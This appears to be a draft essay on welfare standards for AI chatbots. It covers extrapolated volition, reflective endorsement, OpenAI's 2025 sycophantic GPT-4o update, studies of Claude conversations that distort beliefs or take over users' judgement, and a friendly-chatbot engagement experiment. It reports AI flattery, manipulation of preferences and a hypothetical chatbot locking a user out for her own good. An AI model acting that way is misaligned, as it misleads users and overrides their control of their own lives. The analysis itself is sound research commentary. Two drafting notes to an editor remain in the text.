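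Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues have developed an index that takes a weighted sum of people's ratings of many aspects of their lives. They estimated the weights by asking people to choose between pairs of options that improved different aspects. Suppose the choices imply that one point of happiness is worth two points of freedom. A policy that adds one point of happiness and removes three points of freedom then changes the index by 2 − 3 = −1. An economist can measure these changes after the policy takes effect, whereas a person choosing in advance has to predict them.

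Douglas Bernheim, Kristy Kim and Dmitry Taubinsky estimate people's preferences over the mental states they anticipate, including feelings that come from the act of choosing. Their approach could help in the case of the woman who shares her money with a stranger. Her choice doesn't show whether she is better off having the chance to share, but we can estimate this if we know what she expects to feel with and without that chance, and how she trades off such feelings in other choices.

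| Method | What it can correct | What it leaves uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| Telling people how others feel before they choose | Wrong forecasts of feelings | Cravings, neglect of the future, and effects of how the question is worded |
| Describing feelings as part of each option | Wrong forecasts of which feelings an option will bring | The same errors, and failure to imagine the feelings described |
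| Weighting reported well-being by stated preferences | Wrong forecasts of a policy's effects | Mistaken weights, different uses of the scale, and overlap between aspects |
| Estimating preferences over anticipated mental states | The inability of choices to show whether having a choice is good | Wrong forecasts, and anything people value besides mental states |

All four methods use preferences to decide how much feelings matter, so none of them can correct for a person who cares too much or too little about her own happiness. Ng would consider this their main defect, but someone who thinks people may reasonably value things other than happiness would consider it the reason to use them.

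Loewenstein and Ubel concluded that economists have to combine the two kinds of evidence differently in different situations. For a smoker who wishes she could quit, her feelings over the following years probably deserve more weight than what she would pay for a cigarette. A patient who feels fine but still wants to walk again has a stronger claim to have her preference respected. Both judgements seem right, but they depend on a view about which desires are mistakes, which neither mood surveys nor purchase records can provide.

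[Note to the editor, to be deleted: the supplied pages don't cover Hausman's 2010 paper beyond a citation, Olds and Milner's lever experiments, the stated-preference index by Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, or the work of Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky. I describe these from memory, so their details still need confirming.]

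## Can an AI system use extrapolated or endorsed preferences as its standard?

Companies that build AI chatbots train them partly on what users choose and approve of, so they also have to decide which desires are mistakes. A chatbot that does whatever brings people back may be serving a craving, but one that overrules people for their own good needs some other standard of what is good for them. Some researchers have proposed using as that standard what people would want if they knew more and had thought further, or what they approve of on reflection.

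### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) made an early proposal for what a future AI acting on behalf of all humanity should aim at. The basic idea is that what a person decides can differ from what the person wants. In an example from the LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, and he picks box A, but you know the diamond is in box B. If you hand him box A, you follow his decision but don't help him, because he would have picked box B if he had known what you know.

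Yudkowsky's AI would make this kind of prediction about everyone. It would work out what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were "more the people we wished we were", and had developed together for longer. It would then act on the wishes that converged, which is why he called the result coherent.

Knowing more would correct Fred's choice, but not the choice of Ng's Mr. C, who acts against his own calculations. Mr. C may still wish he were someone who acted on them, and an AI that extrapolated from that wish would conclude that he should leave the hotel room. If he had no such wish, extrapolation could leave his preference unchanged, as an ideal adviser might.

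People's wishes may also fail to converge. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who hopes to become chief with a computer scientist absorbed in a mathematical puzzle. If their extrapolated wishes still conflicted, the AI would have no shared wish to act on. Their wishes might agree if we imagined that they had grown up together, but the hunter-gatherer would then have lived a different life, and it isn't obvious that his wishes in that life could stand in for those of the man who exists.

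An extrapolated preference is a prediction, so the person it concerns may never have held it. Reflective endorsement is approval a person actually gives after careful thought, and today's chatbots can ask for it.

### Four standards for one user

Suppose Maya has just moved to a new city and starts talking to a chatbot for three hours a week. She rates these conversations 8 out of 10. Four months later, she talks to it for twelve hours a week and rates the conversations 5. The chatbot's designers could use any of four standards to decide how it should respond.

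| Standard | What the chatbot should do | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | More of whatever brings Maya back | She may return out of habit or craving |
| Momentary approval | Give the replies she rates most highly | She may like flattery, and her ratings leave out what else she could be doing |
| Informed preference | What she would choose if she understood how her use affects her | She may know the facts and still give in to an urge, and predictions of her choice may be wrong |
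| Reflective endorsement | Support the pattern of use she approves of on careful thought | Her answer may depend on how the question is put, or on what months of conversation have done to her |

By the first standard, the chatbot is a growing success. Its designers would be making Marshall's inference from desire to satisfaction.

Her ratings show that something has gone wrong, but a chatbot that aimed at higher ratings would try to make each conversation more pleasant and would have no reason to suggest fewer conversations. Adding up her enjoyment wouldn't help, since the weekly total has risen from 3 × 8 = 24 to 12 × 5 = 60. The relevant comparison is with how she would otherwise have spent the nine extra hours. If she would have rated them 6 instead of 5, she loses 9 points a week on those hours by spending them with the chatbot.

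The designers could find her informed preference by showing her this record and asking how much she wants to use the chatbot. Perhaps she would choose four hours a week. On a lonely evening, though, she might know all this and still want to talk, even while disapproving of the habit. If she approves of four hours a week, the chatbot could help her keep to that limit. Asking her to justify the limit might be a mistake, since the students who gave reasons for choosing their posters were later less satisfied with them.

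### Training on approval

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, released an update to its GPT-4o model that gave users' momentary approval more influence. According to OpenAI, the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models to be more likely to give responses that score highly on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct and whether users like it. The update it discusses added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

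Suppose, for example, that an honest reply scores 7 for accuracy and 5 for approval, while a flattering reply scores 5 for accuracy and 9 for approval.

| Weight on accuracy and approval | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 6.6 | 5.8 |
| 50% and 50% | 6.0 | 7.0 |

Training favours the honest reply with the first set of weights and the flattering one with the second, although users' opinions of the replies haven't changed.

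OpenAI had also tried the update on a small number of users before releasing it, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company's release checks didn't include a test for flattery, and it went with the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

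This is a company's early account of its own mistake. The update combined several changes, and OpenAI didn't report how much of the flattery the thumbs ratings alone caused. Still, users' favourable reactions clearly failed to reveal a fault that the company recognised within days.

### Approving of conversations that may do harm

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar problem in conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, where some of the researchers worked. They used AI models to search for conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, or in which users left moral judgements or important personal decisions to Claude. In one pattern, users asked for the exact wording of romantic messages, sent what Claude wrote, and came back for the next one.

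Severe cases were rare in 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and under 1 percent of those about software.

The researchers then examined more than 500,000 other conversations that users had chosen to rate between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of risk, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations where the risk was moderate or severe.

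When there were signs that harm had actually occurred, users gave below-average ratings if they seemed to have acted against their own values on Claude's advice. Some had sent a message that Claude wrote and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs, however, gave above-average ratings. Ratings can therefore reflect mistakes that users have noticed, but someone who has just come to believe in a conspiracy may still approve of the help.

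These results don't show that people prefer to be harmed. The users who rate conversations may not be typical, and each rating covered a whole conversation, so a user may have liked some other part of it. We also don't know how the same people would have rated a more careful reply. The AI model that classified the conversations came within one level of human judges more than 95 percent of the time, but the scale had only four levels, so calling a moderate case mild would still count as close. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that some people may want to defer to an AI.

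Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which developers use in training to predict which responses people will prefer. They wrote 360 prompts designed to get a chatbot to take over the user's judgement, generated 32 responses to each, and used the preference model to pick the best response from larger and larger samples. If the model favoured responses that took over the user's judgement, it should have picked them more often as the samples grew, but their share changed little. This model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses, therefore didn't make the problem much worse, but it didn't correct it.

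### A month with a friendly chatbot

Maya's visits increased as her enjoyment fell. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether friendly chatbots can separate wanting from liking in this way. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, they recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

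The researchers made five versions of one model by adding or subtracting a fixed pattern in its internal calculations. The friendliest versions joked, claimed to have feelings and expressed personal interest in the user, and the coldest were formal and impersonal. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one version, and to either personal and emotional topics or British politics.

In the first conversation, people found the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people came to find the friendly versions less engaging and the cold ones more engaging. People didn't find the friendly versions any more helpful.

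Signs of wanting, by contrast, increased. People with a friendly version felt sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points on average, and this sadness grew over the month. They also ended the month about 6 points more interested in future AI companionship. Overall, 23 percent of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimated that one additional person would show this pattern for every 23 who used a friendly version instead of a cold one. Among people who also discussed emotional topics, the estimate was one for every 11.

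Using a friendly version of the chatbot for a month had no detectable effect on people's emotional or social health compared with using a cold one. People who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they did no worse than a separate group who had talked to the chatbot once, so the difference may mean only that talking about politics did more good. The comparison with the one-conversation group is weaker because the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to it.

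The study fits Maya's case only in part. The researchers paid participants and set the schedule, so nobody could show wanting by coming back more often. Kirk and colleagues relied mainly on participants' reports of their sadness and intentions, which may not reflect the same process as the wanting that Berridge and Robinson studied in rats. The sadness rose mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose access. The researchers also tested behaviour by letting people spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot. Forty-four percent did, but the friendly versions as a group didn't produce significantly more goodbyes than the cold ones.

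The friendly versions were also still more engaging than the cold ones after four weeks. A company that collected ratings at the end of the month instead of after one conversation would measure more accurately how much users enjoyed the friendliness, but would still choose a friendly version. It would need other evidence to learn that the friendliness brought no lasting benefit. The most appealing version was moderately friendly, and the researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was already more than halfway from the unmodified model to that level.

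### What developers say they want

Anthropic adopts a standard close to reflective endorsement in its 2026 constitution, which describes how it wants Claude to behave. It accepts people relying on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection, such as when someone asks for code and doesn't want to learn to write it. Anthropic also wants people to return to Claude because it does them good, as they would to a trusted friend, and not because they feel compelled to.

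In its equivalent document, the Model Spec, OpenAI asks its models to support users' relationships with other people and not to encourage emotional dependence on the model. It also discourages flattery.

Developers use such documents to produce training material, so the documents can affect how a chatbot behaves. But they describe a company's aims, which it may not achieve. The Model Spec already discouraged flattery when OpenAI released its flattering update. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would start testing for flattery before releases and would block a release over such problems even if users seemed to like the model. Only later measurements can show how well these commitments work.

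Sharma and colleagues studied Claude conversations from before Anthropic published the 2026 constitution, so their findings can't show whether the constitution changed anything. To find out, researchers could ask people some months later whether they approve of how they have come to rely on Claude. Neither the thumbs ratings nor the search for risky conversations measured this.

### Which extrapolation counts?

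Even if an AI could predict exactly how Maya would change under any conditions, it would have to decide which conditions to consider. She could reach different conclusions under different conditions without believing anything false in either case. After a year of making friends in her new city, she might conclude that the chatbot had been a poor substitute, whereas a year of ever better conversations with it might convince her that she had underrated them.

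The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that this problem is fundamental. People's feelings, habits and beliefs are tangled together, and extrapolation is supposed to turn them into a consistent set of values. If people instead had a fixed list of values in their brains, we could give them more information and check that the list stayed the same. But if someone's values are defined as whatever the right method of extrapolation would produce, we can't reject a method because it changes her values.

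Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to him. If reading it is part of becoming fully informed, he would value egoism on reflection, but if the book is a kind of brainwashing, he should exclude it from that process. His saying afterward that the book had opened his eyes wouldn't settle the question, because a brainwashed person would say that too.

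The seemingly neutral option of giving him all the information there is would require a mind far larger than any human's, and he might not understand what a being with such a mind wanted or why. Letting him choose the method makes the result depend on attitudes he hasn't yet examined. If we ask which method his idealised self would choose, we first need a method for finding that self. Yudkowsky wanted the extrapolation to proceed as people would wish it to, which has the same problem.

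The problem is less serious when every reasonable method gives the same answer. Fred wants the diamond however we extrapolate his preferences, and a calm Maya may want to sleep before an important exam on almost any extrapolation of her views. An AI could act on extrapolated preferences in these cases and leave other choices to the person. This resembles Bernheim and Rangel's method, which leaves a range of values when a person's choices conflict. Someone still has to decide which methods are reasonable enough to include.

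Carlsmith still sees a role for reflection. A person can make mistakes in pursuing what she already values, and she can choose to treat the opinion of a better-informed self as important advice. In his view, she decides to give that self authority, because nothing else settles which of her possible selves is the right one.

### Approval that the chatbot helped to produce

Asking Maya what she endorses avoids having to predict what a hypothetical version of her would want. But by the time the chatbot asks, it has been talking to her for four months, and those conversations may have influenced her answer.

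The experiment with friendly chatbots suggests that this could affect her answer. On a 100-point scale from tool to friend, people who used a friendly version rated the chatbot about 14 points closer to friend than people who used a cold one did, although users on average still saw it as more of a tool. After a month, users of the friendly versions were also more inclined to think that AI systems in general are conscious. Someone who has come to see the chatbot more as a friend may approve of spending twelve hours a week with it, even though the idea would have dismayed her before she started.

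Training a chatbot to win her approval could make this worse. The chatbot could win it by helping her live as she wants to, or by changing what she wants until she is satisfied with how she lives, and her answer might be the same in both cases. Most of the Claude users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs expressed no regret, so they would probably have endorsed those beliefs if asked.

Maya's earlier preferences aren't automatically a better guide. She may have thought that only lonely people used chatbots, then tried one and found that it helped her think. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that people change their preferences by learning and reflecting, by adapting to what is available, and sometimes on purpose, for example by practising an art in order to appreciate it. An AI that always protected people's old preferences would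 prevent good changes as well as bad ones. One that served only their current preferences might manipulate them. We would need to tell legitimate changes from illegitimate ones, and there is no agreed way to do this.

A developer can't avoid the problem by asking people once and training on the answers. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) observes that the usual training methods leave a model's standard as it was when developers collected the data, even as users and the world change. If Maya approved of the chatbot in her first month, that would be weak evidence that she still approved in her fifth.

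### Norms for a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that preferences are the wrong target for an AI that helps someone in many parts of life over a long time. They propose that an AI should follow norms suited to its role, much as we expect certain conduct from a doctor whatever her patients want. They also propose that the people an AI affects should negotiate and agree on these norms.

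They argue that developers already do something like this without saying so. When a company pays people to compare two responses, it usually asks which is more helpful, truthful or harmless. Someone can judge that a response is a good explanation of a tax form without wanting it for herself. The comparison is evidence about a standard for responses, although developers often describe the result as matching human preferences.

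On their account, a good assistant allows for being wrong about what a person values. It doesn't assume that what she wants in one situation is what she wants in another. When a choice is hard, it helps her make an informed decision rather than trying to optimise her life. Maya's chatbot could follow such norms without calculating her ideal number of visits. It could tell her plainly how her use has changed and support a limit she sets. Presumably it also shouldn't make her feel guilty for leaving.

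This is easier to put into practice than extrapolating her values, and it would rule out the worst ways of holding on to users. But the right norms depend on the role. People may choose an AI companion because it says it missed them, but a tax assistant has no reason to say that. A company that sets the norms for its own companion may favour whatever keeps customers. If the people affected set them instead, they will have to ask whether such companions are good for their users, and they will disagree for the same reasons that hedonists and preference theorists do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't claim to know exactly what the norms should be, and leave that to society.

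### Using endorsement as a check

Reflective endorsement can still be useful even if it doesn't define what is good for someone. If Maya thinks it over and says she wishes she used the chatbot less, her frequent visits are poor evidence that it benefits her. Her overuse is a mistake by her own standards, as smoking is for someone who pays to put cigarettes out of reach. The designers can recognise this without a theory of welfare or a prediction of what an ideal Maya would want.

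Her endorsement also limits what the chatbot may do for her own good. Suppose it predicts that a wiser Maya would never use it, and locks her out. She may disagree, and the prediction may be wrong or depend on a method of extrapolation that she has no reason to accept. Sharma and colleagues warn that an AI that substitutes its own value judgements for the user's can weaken her control over her life, even when the aim is to help. If the chatbot had to explain why it wanted to restrict her and get her agreement first, she could correct its errors. It could still show her the record of her use, since that informs her without removing any options.

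Users' disapproval of a chatbot is probably more informative than their approval. A chatbot that people come to depend on will tend to make them approve of it, so its influence may explain their approval but can't easily explain their disapproval. Developers could make approval more informative by having someone else ask users after they have spent some time away from the chatbot, and by comparing users randomly assigned to different versions. Keeping the answers out of training would also help, because approval is worse evidence when the chatbot has been trained to produce it.

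None of this would reveal a mistake that a person never recognises. After a month away, Maya might look at her record, accept that she would be happier spending time with other people, and still say that she values the conversations and wants to go back to twelve hours a week. If Ng is right that welfare is happiness, the chatbot is bad for her and the check has failed to detect this. If people can benefit from things other than happiness, she may be right to go back.

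[Note to the editor, to be deleted: the supplied pages don't include Anthropic's 2026 constitution or OpenAI's Model Spec. Apart from the Model Spec's position on flattery, which OpenAI's post confirms, I paraphrase both from memory, so their content still needs checking and the brief quotations you asked for still need adding.]
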